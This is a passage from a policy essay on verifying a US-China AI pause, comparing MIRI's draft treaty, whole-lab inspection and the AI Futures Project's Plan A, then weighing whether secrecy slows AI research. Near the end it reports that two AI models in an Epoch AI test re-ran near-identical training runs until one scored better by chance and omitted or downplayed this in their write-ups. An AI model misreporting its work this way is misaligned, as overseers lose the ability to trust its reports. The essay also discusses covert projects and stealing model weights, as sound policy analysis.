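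A government that meant to cheat would use another building and other staff rather than a company full of foreign inspectors. Choussat and Khoja recognise this and turn to the supply chain. Chip makers would hand over their production and sales records, and auditors would compare the totals with the chips at declared sites, using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. Each government would have some independent evidence about chips from TSMC, but the records for SMIC's chips would come from a company that the Chinese government could order to falsify them, so American auditors would need to be in the factory as well. If trade secrets leak as easily as Choussat and Khoja say, a covert project could easily get up-to-date methods, and the count of chips would matter even more.

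### The deal in Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, also relies on counting chips, but uses the count to control the pace of AI development. The two governments make their deal in 2029. They order chip factories to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. They trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. Astral Codex Ten, whose author Scott Alexander wrote parts of the scenario, reports that it would take one to two years to get the monitoring equipment for these sites ready. That is at or below the low end of the estimates the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected.

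Existing companies would keep training models and selling access to them, under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause when AI reached the level of the best human experts, then use those systems to help make stronger ones safe. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, about ten years later than in the forecasters' scenario without these limits.

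Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give the plan's main estimates in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. About 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would raise the price of each new data centre by perhaps 0.1% to 1%. For a site as expensive as New Carlisle, that would be between $35 million and $350 million.

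If these numbers are even roughly right, money is not a serious obstacle to verification. But they cover only the equipment and leave out the larger losses from the deal, such as the trade secrets companies would give up and the income they would miss because of slower progress. The planners made these estimates themselves, and nobody has yet tried to build such a system between rival states.

The forecasters think there is a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they did, but he recommends the plan because he considers the alternatives worse.

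*AI 2040* also tries to address the short breakout time that comes from keeping chips. By the 2030s the world would have far more computing power than when the deal began, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart at a much faster pace. It proposes that data centres built after the deal be destroyed if the deal fails, and that each side know this in advance.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the scenario for explaining at length how governments would see each other's computing but giving no procedure for deciding what to do with the information. MIRI's draft has such procedures, though its consensus rule could produce deadlock. Under Plan A, the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling, often with ambiguous evidence about whether a model was safe. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, as the Allies' officials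 were in the Second World War, rather than a treaty that the parties sign and then leave alone.

### Compute, research and pace

| | MIRI draft | Whole-lab inspection | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The size of training runs, and research into better methods and chips | Chosen activities inside companies, such as AI systems doing AI research alone | How fast the permitted level of capability rises |
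| Treatment of research | A ban on much of it | Foreign inspectors read it | Companies publish nearly all of it |
| Intrusion | Inspectors at chip plants and data centres; officials keep track of researchers | Inspectors in offices, with access to messages, code and logs | Auditors at chip plants and data centres; the public sees the research |
| Intended length | Possibly decades | Many years, with time to develop better tools | About a decade |
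| Assumed motive for a deal | Both governments fear extinction | Both fear unemployment, terrorism, rogue AI and war | Both fear losing control, and China prefers a tie to defeat |

MIRI and *AI 2040* disagree over research because their agreements have to last for different lengths of time. MIRI thinks making superintelligence safe could take decades. Over that time, better methods would make any fixed cap ineffective, so its agreement has to stop methods from improving. *AI 2040* doubts that any deal would last for decades. It would let methods spread because its plan is to finish within ten or fifteen years, before a dangerous model can be trained on the sort of hardware a university owns. If treaties are as short-lived as *AI 2040* expects, MIRI's halt would probably end before the safety work did. Plan A would run out of time if that work is as hard as MIRI thinks, unless the governments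 extended the pause, which the plan allows.

The reward for hiding a data centre would also be greater under MIRI's low ceiling than under Plan A. In 100 days, 100,000 hidden H100s could do a training run about 430 times the size of MIRI's ceiling, which no lawful developer would be allowed to match. Under Plan A, lawful companies would keep training with far more chips than that, so the hidden site would probably stay behind them. However, MIRI's ban on research would deprive the cheat of new published methods.

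Each proposal intrudes on different people. MIRI's would most affect individual researchers, who could lose their field of work and have officials track their careers. Whole-lab inspection would let researchers keep their jobs but expose their messages to a foreign government. Plan A would most affect the companies' owners, because their methods would become public property. It would need less surveillance of individuals because it has fewer research secrets to protect.

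All three assume that Washington and Beijing will come to want a deal, and this is the assumption with the weakest evidence. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expect that to change once leaders understand the danger. Choussat and Khoja's argument depends less on agreement about extinction, because mass unemployment or an AI-assisted terrorist attack could also give both governments a reason to slow down. According to Plan A, China has an additional motive because it is behind, so a tie would improve its position. The United States would be harder to persuade because it is ahead, and it would have to fear the technology more than it valued being first.

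American chip policy currently has the opposite purpose. In a post on how the AI competition might look in 2028, Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI and supports export controls to keep America ahead. The House Select Committee complains that the United States has not made full use of China's dependence. These controls could help a negotiation, since Washington could offer China chips in exchange for inspections. They also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and as its factories improve, any count of the world's chips will depend more on what Beijing lets inspectors see.

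## The argument that a limit could not be enforced

Many critics accept that inspectors could count chips but still expect a limit to fail. They argue that governments would gain too much by cheating, that the limit would have to control money and people as well as chips, and that trying to impose one could make AI more dangerous. Some of these arguments date from 2023 and don't apply to what supporters now propose.

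### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a Brookings Institution commentary, gave the main objections. It argued that no American agency had clear authority to order a halt, and that a company might have a First Amendment right to train a model on data it had obtained lawfully. The government would have to rely on companies to certify their own compliance, and would almost never detect a violation unless an employee reported it. Nobody had settled how to measure the size of a system or what should happen after the six-month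 halt. A halt in the United States would also not apply abroad.

Later proposals answer several of these points. Brookings contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials such as uranium, while anyone can get data and computing power. Anyone can get a few hundred chips, but not the 200,000 or more H100s that a frontier model needs. Officials would also not have to take a company's word if there were a register of chip clusters, which MIRI proposes in its draft and again in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). FLOP counts are a usable measure of a training run's size, and EU law already uses them.

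Most proposals are now for a joint halt with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who answer every such proposal by saying that America can't pause alone. This is slightly unfair, because some supporters do want America to stop before there is a deal. Lifland would have the United States pause before negotiating, partly to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

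The legal objection has become stronger because MIRI wants to cap training and also stop people from publishing or teaching certain research. Publishing and teaching are much closer to ordinary speech than what companies do with machines. It is also still unclear what should happen when a pause ends.

### The temptation to cheat

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument from incentives in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because, he argues, any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling behind could mean permanent defeat. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the coalition's lead in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and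 lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this temptation as a game between a leading country and a following one. Each country can pause or advance, which gives it four possible payoffs:

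- C if both pause
- T if it advances while the other pauses
- R if both advance
- S if it pauses while the other advances

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing its AI, whether the other pauses or advances, so they end up in a race. A country will accept verification only if the burden is no greater than what it gains from a joint pause instead of a race.

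Monitoring can change the result. Let d be the chance that the others discover a violation in time, and P the violator's payoff if they do. Cheating then brings (1 − d) × T + d × P on average. A country that expects its rival to pause will do the same if C is larger than that, which means

d > (T − C) / (T − P)

Suppose that C is 50 and P is 20. The chance of discovery then has to exceed 63% if T is 100, and 97% if T is 1,000, so a bigger prize requires monitoring that is closer to perfect.

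The argument therefore depends on how much a state would gain from superintelligence, and James Fearon gives reasons to think that Aschenbrenner exaggerates this. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon replies that nobody could test such a complicated attack in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, act unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. If he is right, a state with nuclear weapons could fall behind in AI and still deter an invasion.

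T also depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. If there is a 50% chance that it can't, and losing control is worth −1,000, the average value of T falls from 1,000 to zero. Cheating then makes no sense even without monitoring. But this risk protects an agreement only if leaders believe in it, and those who believe in it least are the most likely to cheat.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that even a government that fears superintelligence should cheat on a pause. Rivals usually keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other for a long time and can punish violations later. But the winner of an AI race might be beyond punishment, and might win before anyone noticed. The essay compares the worst regret each choice could bring, and concludes that pausing while a rival wins would be worse than cheating and suffering sanctions. As a reader objected in the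 comments, this comparison leaves out the possibility that the cheat's own AI destroys it. With that possibility included, cheating could also bring enormous regret, and the comparison no longer clearly favours it.

Another reply is that the prospect of a quick response may deter violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement in which states could break the rules at any time but the others would soon know. The first to defect may gain little, because the others can leave just as quickly. The exception is a violation that brings a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. If monitoring were nearly instant, the violator might have only hours to gain that advantage.

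The leader and the follower also have different reasons to refuse a deal. The leader has more to give up, and the follower might overtake it by cheating. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China.

Plan A assumes that China will want a deal because it is behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at only about eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries and robots, so its leaders may not think they are losing. The AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This is plausible, but both governments must want a deal at the same time.

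Even two willing governments might refuse to admit inspectors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so inspectors would have to see code and training data, which could reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses. They think inspections of nuclear power plants were easier to accept because those inspections reveal little about a country's other forces. They propose instead that a cartel of leading states and companies put identifying marks on military AI.

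Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies strongly to whole-lab inspection but less to a count of chips, which reveals little about how a model works. They also say AI has no choke points, and cite DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. But DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, so its success shows that the controls were loose, not that a developer can do without the supply chain. Vaynman and Volpe also expect no country to gain a decisive lead and expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible. If they are right, the temptation that worries Aschenbrenner is much smaller.

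### Money, emigration and countries outside the agreement

In March 2026 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, put five questions to supporters of a pause. They appear in full in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause*:

1. What would have to be true before a pause between the United States and China could end, and who would decide if the two disagreed?
2. Would America need capital controls to stop investors from funding chip factories, data centres and AI laboratories in other countries?
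3. Would it have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers to stop them from leaving?
4. What should supporters make of the fact that autocracies commonly use such controls?
5. Should the agreement therefore include every country that could host large data centres?

Under the consensus rule in MIRI's draft, one government could not lift the limit alone. A government that disagreed could withdraw, but it would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its own chip clusters. A government that thought it was losing a race might not wait that long.

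In Plan A's scenario, a dispute arises in 2031 after a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, citing the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure as an example. The AI Futures Project answered that it would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none. Ball's question remains open because nobody has a test for the safety of superintelligence that both governments would have to accept.

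MIRI gives its fullest answer on money and emigration in a post about countries that stay outside its agreement. It takes emigration seriously because so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful could greatly help a foreign project. Member states would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, but would not revoke passports. Researchers who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to certain countries. Governments would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for another country to hire.

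So MIRI's answer to Ball is closer to yes than no. Engineers could leave America but could not legally do the same job elsewhere, and investors could send money abroad but not to a lab doing banned research. These controls are narrower than the ones Ball describes, though they would be hard to apply to someone who never came back.

The draft's ban on selling chips and chipmaking machinery to outsiders would probably do more. Member states would also watch their own data centres for foreign customers doing forbidden work, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. A researcher who emigrated would therefore have little hardware to use. Not every country would have to join, but MIRI considers it vital that all countries with very large numbers of advanced chips do. It proposes attracting the rest with access to supervised computing and help with monitoring costs, and threatening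 those that refuse with sanctions and, in extreme cases, the destruction of their hardware.

MIRI admits that one reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. Members that doubted they could stop such a project might give up on the agreement and join the race. Better algorithms could eventually make up for a lack of chips, though MIRI expects this to take a country with few chips many years.

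In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that controls on computing have real downsides but thinks it is wrong to call them authoritarian. Democracies restrict what nuclear weapons scientists may share, but those scientists knew about the restrictions when they took the job. MIRI would impose such restrictions on people whose work had been legal and often public.

Plan A would restrict researchers less but could put users' privacy at greater risk. It would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide serve consumers under a firm promise to keep no record of what they typed, and let up to 100 billion run without that promise. The AI Futures Project says the plan would still work with far more private use. But governments would have physical access to the machines, and users would have to trust governments not to abuse that access.

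### Secret work may be less careful

Opponents of the 2023 pause also predicted that a ban would drive research underground. Illegal laboratories would rent computers in countries without a ban, and the researchers who cared least about safety would be the first to move.

Daniel Kokotajlo explains why hidden work could be more dangerous in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. Kokotajlo has in mind an American company that builds AGI and hides it with the White House's help, but much of the reasoning also applies to a state that is evading a treaty. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of leaders would decide which warnings to take seriously. The leaders would hesitate to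 consult outside experts because each one might leak the secret. If the AI obeyed the leaders, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments inside a secret AGI project, with more speculation and fewer calculations. He guesses that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into finding faults.

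This is a good argument against secrecy but a weaker one against a limit. Kokotajlo expects companies to hide AGI for months even if governments do nothing, and he favours an international slowdown. A ban makes matters worse only to the extent that it turns open projects into hidden ones instead of stopping them. Nobody knows how many would hide. A limit that stopped ten careful projects but missed a careless one might still increase the danger if the careless project had enough chips to succeed.

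### Idle chips

Any agreement that restricts training but lets countries keep buying chips risks a much faster race if it collapses, as Plan A does. Critics made a version of this argument in 2023, when chip performance per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, performance per dollar would be 16 times as high after a ten-year pause and 256 times as high after a twenty-year pause.

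In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson applies the argument to Plan A. The dry tinder is computing power. Under the plan, governments hold back software improvements from about 2030, while the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about five times faster. If the plan collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5²), and if it collapsed in 2040, roughly 600 times faster (5⁴). A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators had banned, and a government that broke the deal could start using them at once.

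A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected in a comment that some steps take a fixed time however many chips are available. For example, an experiment that needs a week to produce a result still takes a week with more chips. The 600-fold figure is therefore probably too high, but even a much slower explosion could leave little time to respond.

Plan A would put each country's data centres within the other's reach, to back up the threat to destroy them if the deal fails. America's would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, and the chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own.

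Davidson doubts that this would work. The other side might need days to detect a violation, by which time the violator could have copied its new models elsewhere and sent troops to defend its data centres. The victim might also decide not to strike. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here stop China from punishing an American violation, because China would lose its own data centres in return. A strike would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the violator could soon rebuild. Finally, the evidence would be less clear than a missile on radar, since experts might disagree about whether a dangerous violation had happened.

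Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards starting with the reverse, stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already bought. However, better software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. MIRI's ban on research into better chips would also limit the build-up, though its draft accepts the short breakout time that comes from keeping existing data centres.

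### If secrecy does slow research

If secrecy does slow research, the longer wait and the added risk of discovery weaken the temptation to cheat behind the inspectors' backs.

Most of the other objections would be as strong as before. A government that threw out the inspectors would no longer need to hide and could put all its chips and researchers to work. A country outside the agreement could do its research openly and welcome emigrants. The two governments could still disagree about when to end the pause, and inspectors would still see secrets that their hosts wanted to protect.

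The worry about careless work would get stronger. If secret research is slow because too few people can criticise it, there would also be fewer people who might notice that the AI was unsafe. Researchers who had fallen behind schedule would also be tempted to save time on safety tests.

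## Does working in secret slow AI research?

Nobody has directly measured how much secrecy slows research, because nobody can run the same project twice, once in the open and once in secret. The best evidence comes from government programmes whose records later became public, and from AI companies that have stopped publishing their methods.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Most of them built or ran plants and did not know what the plants were for. The Army took charge of the work in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945.

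Leslie Groves, the general in command of the Manhattan Project, divided it into compartments, which slowed the work. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had developed a simple way to enrich uranium slightly. The Navy's research was outside the project, and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, did not realize how useful Abelson's method could be until the spring of 1944. Groves had a plant running within months, and the slightly enriched uranium it produced made the other enrichment plants more productive. He later called the failure to see this sooner one of his greatest regrets. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, workers stored enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them enough about what they were handling. Los Alamos had to send physicists to explain the danger.

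The rules inside Los Alamos were looser. Over Groves's objections, Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting where scientists from every division heard about each other's problems. In July 1944 they concluded that plutonium from the project's reactors would not work in the gun design, which fires one piece of nuclear fuel into another. The laboratory had spent more than a year on that design. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and the new design worked a year later. Kantrowitz's theory of cherished errors predicts that a secret project would persist with a mistake that large. Los Alamos may have avoided this because, as he also argued, people who come from open science keep its habits for a while.

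The Manhattan Project took three years, which limits how much secrecy can have slowed it. Building the plants and making enough fuel took about two years, so an open project could not have finished in half the time. Secrecy may have slowed the research more than it slowed the project as a whole, since construction would have taken about as long either way. The project also had an advantage that few covert AI projects could match. American physicists had largely stopped publishing on fission by 1940, and the government then hired a large share of the people who understood it, so the project had less need for outside critics.

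### What the spies carried out

Soviet spies passed on roughly 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two Los Alamos physicists with communist sympathies, each described the implosion bomb. Having two accounts mattered because Soviet officials feared that the Americans had planted a false design. Both men also passed on methods of separating uranium, and other spies supplied plans for Oak Ridge and a tiny sample of enriched uranium. In August 1945, the American government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, and Soviet engineers learned from it which approaches to try.

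The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. It tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design in 1951, so the stolen design probably saved about two years. The Soviet programme still had to find uranium, build reactors and train thousands of engineers, which limited the time saved.

The theft of knowledge also weakened a control on materials. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. Soviet ore was poor, and extracting enough uranium-235 from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slow and expensive. The same ore was good enough to make plutonium in a reactor, but a plutonium bomb needed implosion, and the spies had supplied the design. A stolen training method that cut the compute needed for some capability to a tenth would similarly weaken a limit enforced by controlling chips, because each hidden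 chip would be as useful as ten were before.

### Secret cryptography

The Manhattan Project lasted only a few years, so it is weak evidence of what secrecy does to an organisation over decades. Code-making agencies are a better test. The NSA knew before academics did about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the difference changes. IBM designers also found it in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request, and academics published it only around 1990. Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, invented it a few years before academics did in 1976 and 1977.

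These agencies were still ahead after decades of secrecy, which counts against the idea that secret research steadily decays. But for much of that time they employed far more people on codes than universities did, so their lead may show only that a large secret programme can beat a small open one. They could also read everything the academics published. They were better at making discoveries than at using them. GCHQ did little with public-key cryptography and revealed its work only in 1997, after people outside had made the idea a foundation of secure communication on the internet. An agency's failures are also much less likely to become public than its successes.

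### When secrecy helps an idea

Secrecy may sometimes help research. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) ask why American intelligence agencies have produced radical inventions such as the reconnaissance satellite, although their staff are often barred from sharing ideas even with each other.

In one mathematical model, a researcher has a risky idea and a manager can approve it. A pilot study would give some evidence of whether the idea works, but it can attract political blame because it might look wasteful or immoral. Whoever authorises a step bears most of the blame for it, and the other person bears a smaller share. In an open agency, the researcher has to ask permission for the pilot, and the manager may refuse. In a secret agency, she can run the pilot without asking and go to him only if the results are good.

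A made-up example shows why both may prefer this. Suppose the pilot has a 30% chance of success, which would lead to an invention worth 10 to each of them. Whoever authorises the pilot loses 2, whoever authorises the finished invention loses 6, and the other person loses a fifth as much at each step.

- If the manager approves an open pilot, he can expect 0.3 × (10 − 6) − 2 = −0.8, so he refuses.
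- If the researcher runs the pilot in secret, she can expect 0.3 × (10 − 1.2) − 2 = 0.64, so she goes ahead.
- If the manager doesn't ask what she is doing, he can expect 0.3 × (10 − 6) − 0.4 = 0.8, so he has a good reason not to ask.

Joseph and Poznansky apply the model to two cases from the early Cold War. In one, nobody had yet put a satellite in orbit when the secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, forbade the designers of a reconnaissance satellite to build even a mock-up without his approval. The project's supporters then planned to announce that it was over and restart it secretly at the CIA, where it became CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also changed minds in Washington, so the case is not a clean test.

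The other case is MKULTRA, in which CIA researchers looking for a way to control minds gave people LSD without their knowledge. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, avoided learning the details. After nearly ten years, the chief researcher, Sidney Gottlieb, concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to use. Joseph and Poznansky take this as support for their model, in which researchers drop ideas that fail. But nearly ten years is a long time to pursue a bad idea, and Kantrowitz would have said that open criticism could have ended it sooner.

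The model explains which ideas get a first trial, but not how fast a large project moves afterwards. Joseph and Poznansky write that even secret agencies may share work widely internally once an idea has passed early tests. The model also concerns secrets that researchers keep from their own superiors. A head of state who orders a covert AI project has already accepted the political consequences, and nobody needs a secret pilot to learn that large training runs work. The model fits a small violation better, such as a government laboratory trying a forbidden method on a few hundred chips without telling ministers, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

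### AI companies that stopped publishing

AI companies offer a more direct test. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, design and mix of training text. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all of this, citing competition and safety, and other leading developers have also become more guarded. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access to its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

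AI research does not stall when companies stop publishing their best methods. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half.

This refutes only the strong form of the premise. Companies also spent far more on chips over the same years, and progress might have been faster if they had shared what they learned. They also hide much less than a covert project would have to. Anthropic, for example, is publicly known and recruits openly, millions of people test its models, and its staff can take what they know to a rival.

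Secrets also get out through the product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published the method. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek used distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Whether DeepSeek copied o1 or worked out the method itself, secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of only about four months.

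### How far behind the followers are

Several people have measured how long developers take to catch up with rivals whose methods they cannot see. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days downloadable (open-weight) models took to match the scores of closed models. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

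The lag is longer in some fields. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had half a year earlier. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models in general may lag by up to nine months, and blames export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation.

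These figures are rough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects what mattered when it was written. Still, the estimates all fall between about three and nine months. The leading American companies are closer together than that. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October, with Google just behind.

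The leaders' unpublished methods can't be worth years of progress, because capable rivals stay close without them. They are probably worth less than the full nine months of the Chinese lag, since part of that lag comes from having fewer chips. But these rivals can study the leaders' products. Under a worldwide halt there would be no new frontier models to distil, and a covert project that went beyond the old ones would have to work out how to do so without them.

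A state might also steal a frontier model. The parameters fit in a few terabytes, and anyone with free access to them can copy them easily. AI Frontiers describes a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The lowest level keeps out hobbyists, and the highest is meant to withstand spy agencies that assign a thousand or more people to an attack. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that nobody yet knows how to put a model online and be sure that attackers cannot extract its parameters. A state that stole a finished model would get its abilities without a training run, so a cap on training would not stop it.

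### How many people it takes

The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the company's main model in December 2024, lists about 200 contributors, including people who labelled data or worked on business matters. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 people, but DeepSeek's example suggests that a few hundred skilled people can get close to the frontier if they have the chips and can read what others publish. The Manhattan Project needed tens of thousands of people, mainly to build and run plants. The comparable work in AI is making chips and building data centres, and a state could do much of it openly for permitted uses.

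Small teams are easier to hide. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing the project, a team of 1,000 has a 63% chance of exposure within a year, while a team of 200 has an 18% chance. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers and recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, although it published papers and hired openly. This suggests that outsiders weren't watching closely, but it is weaker evidence about whether a team that stopped publishing and hiring could have done as well.

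### Research with fewer people

If AI systems do more of the research, a covert project may need even fewer people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* makes this argument about companies. To illustrate strict secrecy among human workers, it describes an imagined North Korean scientist on a secret military project who may not leave the site, takes regular lie-detector tests and knows that the authorities read everything he writes. Such measures are expensive and make people work badly. Both problems would be much smaller with AI workers, because managers can record everything an AI system reads and writes, erase its memory afterwards and keep it from leaving. A small group of scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers. The essay says that energy use and staff leaks might still reveal a project, and rates a secret takeoff as plausible but somewhat unlikely.

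METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI already does a good deal of this work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers.

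A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for each researcher, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Some progress comes from using more compute in training, which AI assistance does not speed up directly. Methods therefore have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of research follows a simple formula:

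speed = √(labour × experimental compute)

If compute stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates roughly ten times as much, because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

This would seem to help a state with few researchers, but a shortage of chips could outweigh the gain. By the same formula, a covert project with ten times the effective labour and a hundredth of the chips would work at √(10 × 0.01), or about a third of the original speed. It would actually be slower than that, because the AI workers would run on chips that the experiments need. Mowshowitz (2026) also stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had internal models stronger than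 any it had released, whereas a covert project would probably have to start with open or stolen models.

AI did much worse when Epoch AI tested whether it could do a whole research project alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining, with 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. It compared their methods with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method, apparently adapted from ones it already knew, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable's method brought no improvement.

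The models also misreported their work. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable's mentioned it only in passing. Newer models, whose training data probably described the human technique, did better but still fell short of it, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out an idea, not only in thinking of one.

The two findings are compatible. METR studied skilled people working with AI and a lot of compute, whereas Epoch AI studied AI working without people on a small budget. Together they suggest that a covert project could already manage with fewer programmers and junior researchers, but would still need experienced people to choose the problems and check the answers. Secrecy makes checking harder because a closed project has fewer people who might notice that a promising result is only noise.

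Epoch AI's result covers one task and may not hold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### How much delay, and for which state

The evidence suggests that secrecy would add some months to perhaps two years to a Chinese project that would otherwise take several years. Chinese companies already stay within about nine months of the frontier without seeing American methods, and the stolen bomb design, a far more valuable secret than most, saved the Soviet Union about two years. A covert Chinese team could also draw on the country's lawful AI companies. Security screening would exclude fewer good candidates than it would in an American project, since AI Frontiers reports that nearly half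 of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China.

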